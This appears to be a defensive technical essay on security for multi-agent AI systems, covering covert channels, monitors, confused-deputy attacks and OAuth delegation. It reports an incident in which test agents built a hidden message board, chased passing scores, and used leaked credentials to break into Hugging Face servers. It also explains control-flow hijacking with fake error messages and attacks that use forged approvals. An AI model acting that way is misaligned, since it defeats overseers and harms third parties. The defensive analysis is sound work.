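The refund team's four agents form six pairs, and all six can communicate because every agent reads and posts in one channel. Suppose the retailer replaces that channel with direct links to the coordinator, so that only three pairs can communicate directly. Later, someone creates a folder for photographs of damaged goods and, to save time, lets all four agents read and write in it.

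| Pair | Links to the coordinator only | With the shared folder |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and coordinator | Open | Open |
| Payments and coordinator | Open | Open |
| Supplier's agent and coordinator | Open | Open |
| Reader and payments | Closed | Open |
| Reader and supplier's agent | Closed | Open |
| Payments and supplier's agent | Closed | Open |

The new design stopped three pairs of agents from communicating directly, but the folder lets them do so again. The supplier's agent can now leave a text file for the payments agent, and the coordinator may never see it.

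A diagram of the team would probably omit the folder, so the retailer should start its inventory by listing resources. For each one, it records which agents can change it, which can observe it, how long the contents last and who keeps a log. Every agent that can change a resource has a path to every agent that can observe it. If the payments agent can read the folder but not write to it, the supplier's agent can influence the payments agent through the folder, but not the other way round. The retailer then looks for chains, such as a note that passes from a customer record into a nightly report and from there to another agent.

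The inventory should include services that people rarely think of as storage, such as software caches, calendars, log viewers, test databases and outside websites where agents can post. The retailer needs to take the permissions from the running system, because the design documents may be out of date. As a test, the retailer can have one agent leave a harmless marker in each resource, then check which other agents can find it.

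### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested agents that were supposed to have no channels between them. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of its training and test agents were meant to work in isolation. Each ExploitGym agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without direct internet access. But the agents could all install software from the same internal package store, Artifactory, and they could also leave things there.

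OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents had used the store to communicate since May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing data file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. An internal team noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

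On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down. OpenAI took it offline, revoked credentials, blocked the weaknesses it had found and started a fresh copy. Starting afresh also erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the message board existed or how much the communication mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents still shared a store.

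Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events of the following week in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and that some were exchanging messages through the new store by the afternoon of 8 July. That evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started what became the main board by asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

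By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the board. OpenAI had not intended any of the roughly 719,000 possible pairs of these agents to communicate. Agents went to the board mainly for difficult tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

No person put any of the agents in charge. On the morning of 9 July, an agent with the same task as the board's founder, but a much larger computing budget, took over the founder's notes and began assigning work. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this self-appointed coordinator sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents passed parts of its assignments on to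 others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that began with it. But other agents sent most of the assignments, so removing this one would probably not have ended the cooperation.

The agents also developed conventions, setting up personal mailboxes when the board became crowded and using words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other's work. These conventions did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing messages, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

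Much of the activity on the board was aimed at getting passing scores on tasks the agents could not solve. Agents began searching Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents found ways into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack, bringing the total to about 700. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined, though some perhaps only briefly. OpenAI found that the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

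Messages on the board could override an agent's earlier judgement. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents read the board and declined to take part.

The attack had largely died down before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same time, and by early that day all eleven of the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because they saw no agents discussing budgets that were about to run out together. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. According to its own account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on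 Hugging Face* (2026), it recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from 9 to 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut out the earlier agents, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that they had left in the package store, and used them to regain administrator access to the store. OpenAI's own alert came the same day. The next day, its staff found evidence linking their agents to the attack and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages.

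Erasing the first board had not removed the tendency to build one. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack while the first board existed. It later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had increased during one of the training runs that contributed to this model. An operator that clears a shared store may therefore face agents that have already learned to look for one.

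In Lampson's terms, the board was a storage channel, and anyone who looked could see its messages. OpenAI later copied the part of the store that held the main board. The copy had roughly 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. On an initial inspection, fewer than 5 per cent of the others looked like ordinary use. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not assess that claim, and OpenAI has improved its monitors with the incident in mind.

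If OpenAI had listed the resources that its agents could both read and write, the list would have included the package store. The list alone might not have prevented the attack, since people at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June without recognising how serious it was. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed break-ins by their own models during testing, but does not link them to message boards.

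Wijk and colleagues report several limits to their investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreed questions did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards or response were adequate. They could not run the main model involved. Their data covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified in small tests.

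The investigators also had to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and gave most of this work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied. The message total is fairly reliable because it comes from the contents of the store, but the coordinator's share of assignments is a much rougher figure because it depends on how AI systems classified the messages.

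### Monitoring a shared conversation

If all the agents' communication goes through one shared conversation, software can monitor it. Gosmar and Dahl propose "sentinel agents" that check messages for prompt injection, false factual claims and leaks of personal data. Sentinels also look for patterns across messages, such as sudden bursts of activity or synchronised replies that may indicate collusion. They can combine fixed text rules, statistics, look-ups in reference sources and a language model's judgement. They report to a coordinator agent, which can isolate the participant concerned.

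An operator can place a sentinel beside each agent or in a gateway that all messages pass through. In either position, the sentinel can block a message before any other agent reads it, but it adds some delay. A badly designed gateway can also become a bottleneck, or stop the conversation if it fails. The operator can instead let the sentinel listen to the conversation as one more subscriber. This adds almost no delay, but the sentinel can raise an alarm only after the other agents have received the message.

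Gosmar and Dahl tested a simple monitor that listened to a conversation between three travel-planning agents. They inserted 162 artificial attacks: 110 prompt injections, 49 attempts to extract secrets, and 3 prompts intended to produce false claims. The monitor detected all of them. But the test set contained no harmless messages, so a program that flagged everything would also have scored 100 per cent. The test also included so few false-claim prompts that a monitor that catches only 37 per cent of them would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

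Gosmar and Dahl acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms or how much each part of the sentinel contributed. They also switched off quarantine, so the test does not show that the system can contain an attack. Such a monitor could be impractical if it raises too many false alarms. If the refund team posted 2,000 messages a day and the sentinel wrongly flagged 2 per cent of them, the manager would have 40 false alarms to check every day.

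A sentinel that uses a language model also reads the attacker's text, so the attacker may be able to hijack it too. It also can't detect coordination outside the conversation it monitors. For example, a sentinel on OpenAI's official tool for collaboration between some agents would have missed the message board in the package store. Even in a monitored conversation, permitted messages can carry hidden content.

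### Separate storage or shared storage

An operator could give each agent storage that no other agent can read or write, which would close the most capable of the unintended channels. The agents would then lose the benefits of each other's work unless the operator provided another route. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents on the board reached milestones that a single agent, even a long-running one, probably could not have reached. The researchers could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, and during the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to pass the test, which was their main goal. Still, a legitimate team also depends on sharing discoveries and avoiding duplicate work, so OpenAI does not regard communication between agents as a problem in itself.

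Shared storage can also serve security. OpenAI provided an internal package store, Artifactory, partly so that agents would not need to contact public software sites directly. It could have kept that benefit by filling the store itself and giving agents read-only access. But the store would also have had to hide each agent's activity from the others, because Artifactory's cache showed agents what others were installing even before any agent left messages.

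How much agents should be able to share depends on their work. The ExploitGym agents had separate tasks and no legitimate reason to share anything, so giving them separate storage would have been less convenient for OpenAI and used more computing resources, but it would not have prevented any useful cooperation. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment and required stronger sandboxes there. The refund team's agents have to pass information to each other, and if they were completely separated, the payments agent would have nothing to do.

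The retailer can start with separate storage and add a channel only where a task needs one. The supplier's agent could write photographs to a folder that only the coordinator can read, and the payments agent could read a record of signed approvals that no other agent can change. That would return the team to three pairs, all on links the retailer logs. But every photograph and summary would have to go through the coordinator, which would slow the team down and let an attacker who hijacked the coordinator influence all the other agents. If the retailer finds this too slow and keeps a shared store, it will need access rules within it.

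## Does a message from another agent carry authority?

Closing the direct link between the supplier's agent and the payments agent would not have stopped the refund on order 4417. The coordinator requested that refund over a link the retailer intended, and the payments agent took the request as sufficient reason to pay. In the OpenAI incident, agents similarly accepted assignments from a coordinator that nobody had put in charge. The false refund is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is older than language models.

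### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

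Hardy explains what is wrong with the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse file names in SYSX, but some people have legitimate access to that directory. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

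He traces the problem to the compiler acting on authority from two sources. It held the licence so that it could write statistics, and the user's permissions so that it could write debugging output. When it asked to open a file, it could not specify which of the two it meant to use, so the operating system accepted either. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A program only has to name a resource and an operation, and the system allows the action if any permission the program holds would cover it. Because anyone can pass on a name, anyone who can get one to a privileged program may be able to use that program's permissions.

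Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler choose between its two sets of permissions, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference to a file that also grants the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses only that capability to write there. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler.

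### From file names to messages

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in a group of agents. A user asks an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work to others, to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user permitted only reading. The finance agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the tool makes the payment. The tool authenticated its caller but had no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

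Hardy's attacker had to supply a file name to fixed code. With AI agents, the request is a sentence inside a document. Whether an agent acts on it depends on the model and the wording, so an agent that refuses one version in a test may accept a reworded one.

In the refund team, the payments agent's permission to refund up to $500 per order corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the order number and amount correspond to the file name. Besides the origin of the approval, the relay loses the purpose for which the retailer let the reader agent open email, which was to learn what customers want, not to take orders from them. It also loses scope, because a real approval would have covered one order, one amount and one payee, while the payments agent used a standing permission that covers every order. Dantuluri and Sundi write of such cases, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."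 They require that every step's authority be cryptographically traceable to a human grant.

Information about a message's origin can be lost without any attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked language models acting as safety monitors to approve or refuse 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard. One version had a note marking the claimed authorisation as unverified, while another had a note stating only that the action was authorised. Removing the mark raised approvals from 5 to 60 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and from 6 to more than 98 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Some monitors ignored the mark. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4 per cent of the actions when no note claimed authorisation, and 99 per cent when a note claimed it but marked the claim as unverified.

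Hu then checked how often ordinary processing removes the mark. Summaries lost the mark's meaning in 10 to 13 per cent of cases, and notes compressed for storage in memory lost it in 36 to 90 per cent, depending on the model. After a summariser and a memory compressor had processed the notes, three monitors approved 57 to 81 per cent of the risky actions, against at most 5 per cent when the mark was intact. The models in that chain were small, and Hu wrote the 40 actions for the test, so larger models in real use may behave differently.

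Replacing the bare claim with one that began "VERIFIED" made little difference on these actions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 61 per cent of them, compared with 60 per cent for the bare claim. The monitors could not check either claim, and anyone who can get text into the channel can write "verified".

### Control-flow hijacking

Some messages between agents contain results, while others report progress, for example that a task is finished or that a file would not open. A coordinator uses these progress reports to decide which agent to call next, and an attacker can forge them without relying on a careless summary. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) did this in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*. They call the attack control-flow hijacking because it changes which agents act and in what order.

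In the simplest example, a user asks to see the contents of a file, and the coordinator sends a file-reading agent. The file contains a malicious program, preceded by a fake error message stating that the file can be viewed only by running it as a Python program. The file-reading agent passes on the message, and the coordinator tells a code-running agent to run the file. The program then gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

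Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though Crew AI worked only with the two OpenAI models. They ran each variant ten times. A malicious web page got the systems to run its code in 45 to 64 per cent of trials, averaged across models. Rates for individual combinations of framework and model ranged from 2 per cent, for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT, to 100 per cent, for GPT-4o-mini in a version of AutoGen where agents take turns in a fixed order. Earlier prompt-injection texts, written to command a single agent, succeeded in at most 1 per cent of trials. Triedman and colleagues therefore treat their attack as distinct from prompt injection, though it fits a broader definition of the term.

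The GPT-4o results are the clearest evidence that the relay mattered. When the user directly asked GPT-4o to run malicious code, it refused in 72 per cent of trials and never ran the code. In the web attack, where the request arrived as another agent's error report, systems built on GPT-4o ran the code in 58 to 90 per cent of trials, depending on the framework.

Warnings also got lost. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings beside the code. But it reported success to the coordinator, which then told the agent to run the program.

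These models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Better models may still have the weakness. In tests of data theft on Crew AI, attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the coordinator than with GPT-4o-mini. Triedman and colleagues think this is because the stronger model completes multi-step plans more reliably. The attack also exploits the coordinator's tendency to try another way when the first attempt fails, which users want it to do.

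Other researchers have produced similar failures. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) presents working demonstrations that redirect control between agents. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a malicious payload when another agent asked it to, even though no prompt injection targeted that model.

### A forged approval in a four-agent pipeline

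Many teams place a reviewing agent before any risky step, but this helps only if the reviewer is sound. Safin and colleagues measured what happens when the reviewer is unsound. In their pipeline, a supervisor passes each task to a researcher, which gathers information, then to a validator, which approves or rejects the task, and finally to an executor, which changes a database of email records. Only the researcher and the validator use a language model. They used 60 test tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran the main tests three times.

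The paper describes tests of two attacks. In the first, called memory poisoning, a hostile routine replaced the validator's review and forged an approval. In the strongest version of this attack, the routine also had the secret key that the system used to sign approvals. In the second attack, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a fabricated approval, with a confidence score and a claim about its source. The validator read a summary without any information about its true origin.

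The defence was in the executor, which required a signed token valid for one task and one use, then queried a policy oracle, a separate program that checks whether the action and resource are permitted. Safin and colleagues scored the validator and the outcome separately. Their judgment bypass rate is the share of unsafe tasks under attack in which the attacker got past the validator's genuine review, whether or not the task then went ahead.

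| Attack | Executor's checks | Judgment bypass rate | Unsafe tasks carried out | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged approval in memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval in memory | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fabricated approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Fabricated approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

The first attack has a bypass rate of 100 per cent by design, because the hostile routine never calls the model. The finding is that the executor carried out no unsafe task even though the review failed every time.

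The second attack caused no unsafe action even with the checks off, but the fabricated approvals made the validator so cautious that it rejected about half of the safe tasks. The executor's checks cannot explain the fall from 59.3 to 49.1 per cent, since they act only after the validator approves. The three runs also varied widely, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the lower figure was 28 to 70 per cent.

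Safin and colleagues then removed the executor's checks one at a time, against an attacker who held the signing key. With only the token check, the system did no better than with no defence, because the attacker could correctly sign a forged approval. With only the policy oracle, it did as well as with both. They write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". A valid signature shows that someone used the key, so anyone who steals the key can do whatever the system permits based on a signature. They ran each condition only once and did not test attackers without the key, against whom signed tokens should be most useful.

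The oracle's first policy came from the same labels that the researchers used to score the tasks, so its perfect result shows only that the executor followed the policy. The researchers repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe action. But the same people had written both the list and the tasks, and an operator's list could well contain mistakes.

Adding an observer, one more model call between the researcher and the validator, recovered much of the blocked work. The observer removed claims that someone had already approved or verified a task and left the other details in place. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1 to 7.4 per cent, or from about 53 to 8 of 108 trials. The validator wrongly approved about 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, but the executor stopped all three. The planted approvals were blatant, so a subtler attacker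 would probably get more past the observer. Subtler approvals would not affect the policy oracle, which never reads the documents.

### Rules about where information has been

The oracle in that pipeline checks the proposed action but not what led to it. SEAgent, a framework by Ji and colleagues, checks both. It uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces rules on every agent whatever that agent decides. While the agents handle a request, SEAgent builds a graph with a point for each user, agent, tool and database, and an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. Fixed labels record details such as whether a source is trustworthy and how sensitive a tool is. When an agent tries to use a tool, ordinary software compares the path leading to that call with the rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, it allows the call.

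A test with a smart lock showed why requests from unverified agents need to be restricted. In a system called AIOS-AutoGen, a newly installed search agent had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every search. It had no access to the lock, but it broadcast its request to all the agents, and the trusted smart-lock agent opened the door. SEAgent forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie between them. When this rule was applied, SEAgent blocked the unlocking.

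InjecAgent is a set of attacks on agents that use tools. Between 7 and 80 per cent of these attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, depending on the category, as did 39 per cent of the attacks in AgentDojo. With SEAgent, no attacks from either set succeeded. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both in tasks that needed at least three tools.

There is less evidence for teams of agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused-deputy attacks between agents, so they relied on case studies such as the smart lock. They tested SEAgent's usefulness with teams of five and nine agents, but without enforcing the rules, because the tools were simulated and had no labels. The test does not show how often the rules would interrupt a working team.

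Rules like SEAgent's would constantly interrupt the refund team. One of them blocks sensitive actions that follow from unfiltered outside content. It would block the refund on order 4417, because the request began in a customer's email and passed through the reader agent and the coordinator to the payments agent. Every honest refund request takes the same path, so the rule would block those too. The retailer could have SEAgent ask the manager each time instead, but SEAgent then offers the option "Always allow this pattern". A busy manager who chose it would create a permanent exception that also covers false refunds. The path shows that a customer's text influenced the payment, but not whether anyone checked the customer's claim.

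### Teaching models to distrust, or checking the action

One remedy is to train or instruct models to rank what they read, with the operator's instructions at the top and retrieved documents and other agents' messages further down. This needs little new software, and it might handle situations that no written rule covers.

The results so far are uneven. Hu told monitors not to accept a claimed authorisation unless someone had verified it. Some models followed this instruction, others refused legitimate requests, and others continued to approve unverified ones. Ji and colleagues attacked SecAlign, a method that fine-tunes models to resist injected instructions. Their attack took a homeowner's request to read guests' messages and added a command to open the front door. They report that the attack was still highly feasible. Safin and colleagues' validator avoided every unsafe approval but also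 rejected half the safe tasks.

Ranking would also do little for order 4417. The task did come from the coordinator, which would be high in any sensible ranking, and a payments agent could not do its job if it distrusted the coordinator.

The other remedy is to check authorisation outside the model, when the agent acts. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) distinguishes whether an agent has a refund tool from whether it may make a particular refund, two questions that agent software often merges. He audited the public code of three widely used toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks the amount or recipient against a policy before carrying out a call. Developers can add such a check.

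His own gate, ScopeGate, does this in a fixed order. It refuses any tool the operator has not listed, then any recipient or other restricted value outside the permitted set, then any amount above the limit. Where an action must not happen twice, it also requires an identifier that lets the service detect a repeat. Any error counts as a refusal. The permitted values must never come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, since an attacker who can influence the request could then also influence the policy.

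The gate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. An earlier version had let through an amount of "NaN" ("not a number") because the test for amounts above the limit did not catch it. Mellafe Zuvic wrote both the gate and its tests, and the payments were simulated, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

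He also measured how often models attempted a forbidden action when attackers presented it as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models did so in 60 per cent of trials on average, and 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. A more resistant model would help a retailer because fewer bad requests would reach the gate. But 19 per cent is far too high to let the model alone decide who gets paid.

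### An approval the payment service can check

The refund on order 4417 would pass all of ScopeGate's checks if the retailer set them up in the obvious way. The payments agent is allowed to use the refund tool, the money goes to a real customer, $480 is below the limit, and the refund is not a repeat. Only the claim that the manager agreed is false. To catch that, the payment service needs the approval itself in a form that software can verify.

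Suppose the manager approves refunds on a separate screen that no agent can operate. The screen creates a record containing the order number, amount, recipient, expiry time and a single-use number, and signs it with a key that no agent can reach. The agents may pass the record along. Before paying, the payment service verifies the signature, compares every field with the requested refund, and confirms that nobody has used the record before.

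| | A message that the manager has approved | A signed approval record |
|---|---|---|
| Who can produce it | Anyone whose words an agent might repeat | Only someone who can use the manager's key |
| What it covers | Whatever the next agent takes it to mean | Order 4417, $480, the customer's original card |
| Effect of a careless summary | The source, or a doubt about it, may disappear | An altered record fails the signature check |
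| Reuse | Agents can repeat it indefinitely | The payment service accepts it once |

With this arrangement, the false refund fails no matter what the customer, the reader agent or the coordinator writes. The agents can still suggest a refund to each other and explain why, but their messages don't give anyone more authority to pay it.

The record works like Hardy's capability because it both identifies the refund and permits it. The retailer must also withdraw the payments agent's standing permission to refund up to $500. Otherwise the payment service would accept either a record or the agent's own permission, and an attacker who hijacked the agent would use the permission. Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to their old mechanisms sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both.

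Safin and colleagues' comparison is a reason to check more than the signature. If the payment service also checks that the order exists and refunds only the card that paid for it, someone who steals the manager's key still cannot send money to an account of their choice. The approval screen should take the order details from the retailer's database and label the customer's story as a claim. If it shows only the reader agent's summary, an attacker can deceive the manager into giving a genuine signature.

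Signing every refund would take up much of the manager's day. For small amounts, the manager could instead sign a rule in advance. For example, the rule could let the payment service refund up to $50 once the warehouse scanner has registered the returned item. No agent writes the scanner's records, and the authority for each refund still comes from a human decision.

### Can an outside check judge intent?

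A common objection is that software outside the model can check only an agent's actions, while the danger lies in the reasons for them. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent may use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, and a permission check treats both as the same action.

The objection is weaker for payments than it seems. The payment service only has to confirm that the refund matches the manager's decision, because the manager already judged intent when signing.

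The objection holds for emails that an agent opens, because no person approves each one. The operator has to limit the consequences instead. The retailer can restrict the reader agent to one mailbox that never receives password resets. It can also block the path from sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email, as one of Ji and colleagues' rules does. A hijacked agent could then read a reset link but not email it to anyone. The same rule would also block an employee's legitimate request to forward a document containing personal data.

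Comparing an agent's plan with the user's request is another way to check intent, but Ji and colleagues found that it can also fail. CaMeL fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before it reads any untrusted text. In their test, a homeowner asked it to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, so CaMeL carried out the planned steps and gave the attacker access. The plan matched the homeowner's intention, but the ID was wrong, and detecting that would have required comparing it with a reliable record of the daughter's ID.

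Shi and colleagues propose making permission depend on how far the system can trust the agent at that moment. They would allow an action only if

*T*<sub>B</sub> × *T*<sub>I</sub> / *R*<sub>P</sub> ≥ *θ*,

where *T*<sub>B</sub> is trust in the agent's information, *T*<sub>I</sub> is trust in its plan, *R*<sub>P</sub> is the harm the action could do, and *θ* is a safety threshold, typically above 1. With invented values of 0.5 for the customer's email, 0.8 for the plan and 0.8 for the harm of a wrong refund, the result is 0.5, and the system would refuse. If the result fell just short of the level for automatic approval, the system would ask a person.

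Such a score could help the retailer decide which refunds deserve the manager's attention. Its reliability depends on where the numbers come from. Ordinary software can record that text arrived in a customer's email, but if a language model estimates how trustworthy the plan is, the attacker's text may influence the estimate. The retailer could safely let a low score hold back a refund that has a valid approval record, but it should not accept a high score in place of that record.

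## How can permissions shrink as work is passed on?

The manager's signed record permits one refund of a fixed amount, which works when the manager already knows the details of the claim. But suppose a customer complains that part of order 1042 arrived broken, and the manager wants the team to settle the complaint for up to $500 before 17:00 without asking again. The coordinator needs authority to spend up to $500 while it investigates, but the payments agent should receive authority only for the amount the settlement requires. Security engineers call this narrowing of authority "attenuation". A participant may pass on all or part of its authority, but never more than it has.

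### Bearer tokens and tokens bound to a key

A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes it as a token a program can present with no proof beyond the token's contents. Login cookies, many API keys and "unlisted" web links work this way. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) attributes the popularity of bearer tokens to their speed and simplicity. Bearer tokens also work for people without an account, such as a first-time visitor filling a shopping cart.

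In a group of agents, a bearer token can spread by accident. If the coordinator pasted one into the refund team's shared channel, every participant and anyone who later read the log would have it.

A holder-bound token works only with a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes one method. The payments agent's software creates a pair of keys and sends a signed statement with its request for a token. The server that issues the token ties it to the public key. Each time the agent uses the token, its software attaches a new statement signed with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token.

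Binding also changes how agents delegate. The coordinator can't hand its own token to the payments agent, because the payments agent doesn't have the coordinator's key. Someone has to issue a second token, and can give it narrower permissions than the first.

The protection depends on keeping the key safe. When Dantuluri and Sundi gave a simulated attacker the victim's workload identity (the certificate that a platform issues to a running program), the stolen token worked. If an attacker hijacks the payments agent, the agent's own software will sign whatever request the hijacked model makes. The attacker then doesn't need to steal anything, and only a narrower token helps.

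### Asking a server for a narrower token

OAuth is a widely used family of standards that lets a program act for someone without knowing that person's password. An authorisation server issues tokens, and services check them when the program calls. Token Exchange, added in 2020, lets a program trade one token for another.

Suppose the coordinator has a token showing that it acts for the manager, and sends that token to the payments agent with the task. The exchange goes as follows.

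1. The payments agent logs in to the authorisation server and sends two tokens. The subject token, which came from the coordinator, identifies the manager as the person the agent is working for. The actor token identifies the payments agent.
2. The agent names the service where it will use the new token, and the permissions it wants there, which OAuth calls scopes.
3. The server validates both tokens and applies the retailer's policy. The subject token may include a "may_act" field that names who may act for the manager, and the server can compare this with the actor token.
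4. If the policy allows it, the server issues a new token for the payment service. In one of the examples that Jones and colleagues give, the new token lasts one minute.

The new token contains these fields, among others:

```
"sub": "manager",
"act": {
  "sub": "payments-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
}
```

The first line names the person the agents are working for. The outer "act" field names the current actor, and the inner one names the agent that acted before it. In a longer chain, each earlier actor sits one level deeper.

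If the payments agent sends no actor token, the server can issue only a token in the manager's name. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the manager. The retailer's logs would then record the agent's refunds under the manager's name.

The chain of names has almost no effect on what the agents may do. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only". One of SEAgent's path rules might require the payment service to refuse a refund if the supplier's agent had handled the request two steps earlier, but the service could not refuse it for that reason. The retailer could instead apply the rule at the authorisation server, which can refuse an exchange while the supplier's agent is still the current actor.

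The authorisation server writes the chain, and the standard does not require each agent to sign its own step. This may be enough inside one company, where everyone relies on the same server, but it is weaker when a task crosses several companies. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain from one exchange to the next, and they propose six formats. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across OAuth's token types, or to record what kind of actor each one is. Both are drafts that expire before the end of 2026 unless renewed.

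Token Exchange allows the new token to carry fewer permissions than the old one but does not guarantee it, because the server's policy determines how broad the new token is. A careless request can also cover more than its writer meant. If an agent asks for the scopes "read" and "refund" at both the order database and the payment service, it is effectively asking for both scopes at both services. The exchange also leaves the old token valid, and cancelling the old token need not cancel the new one, which can make it harder for an operator to stop a whole chain quickly.

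### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Token Exchange requires agents to contact a server at every step. Birgisson and colleagues designed a token called a macaroon, whose holder can narrow its permissions without contacting a server. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly produce the right code without the key or work out the key from the code.

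The payment service keeps a secret key *k*. After the manager approves a settlement for order 1042, the service computes a chain of codes, using each code as the key for the next.

- *s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*k*, identifier)
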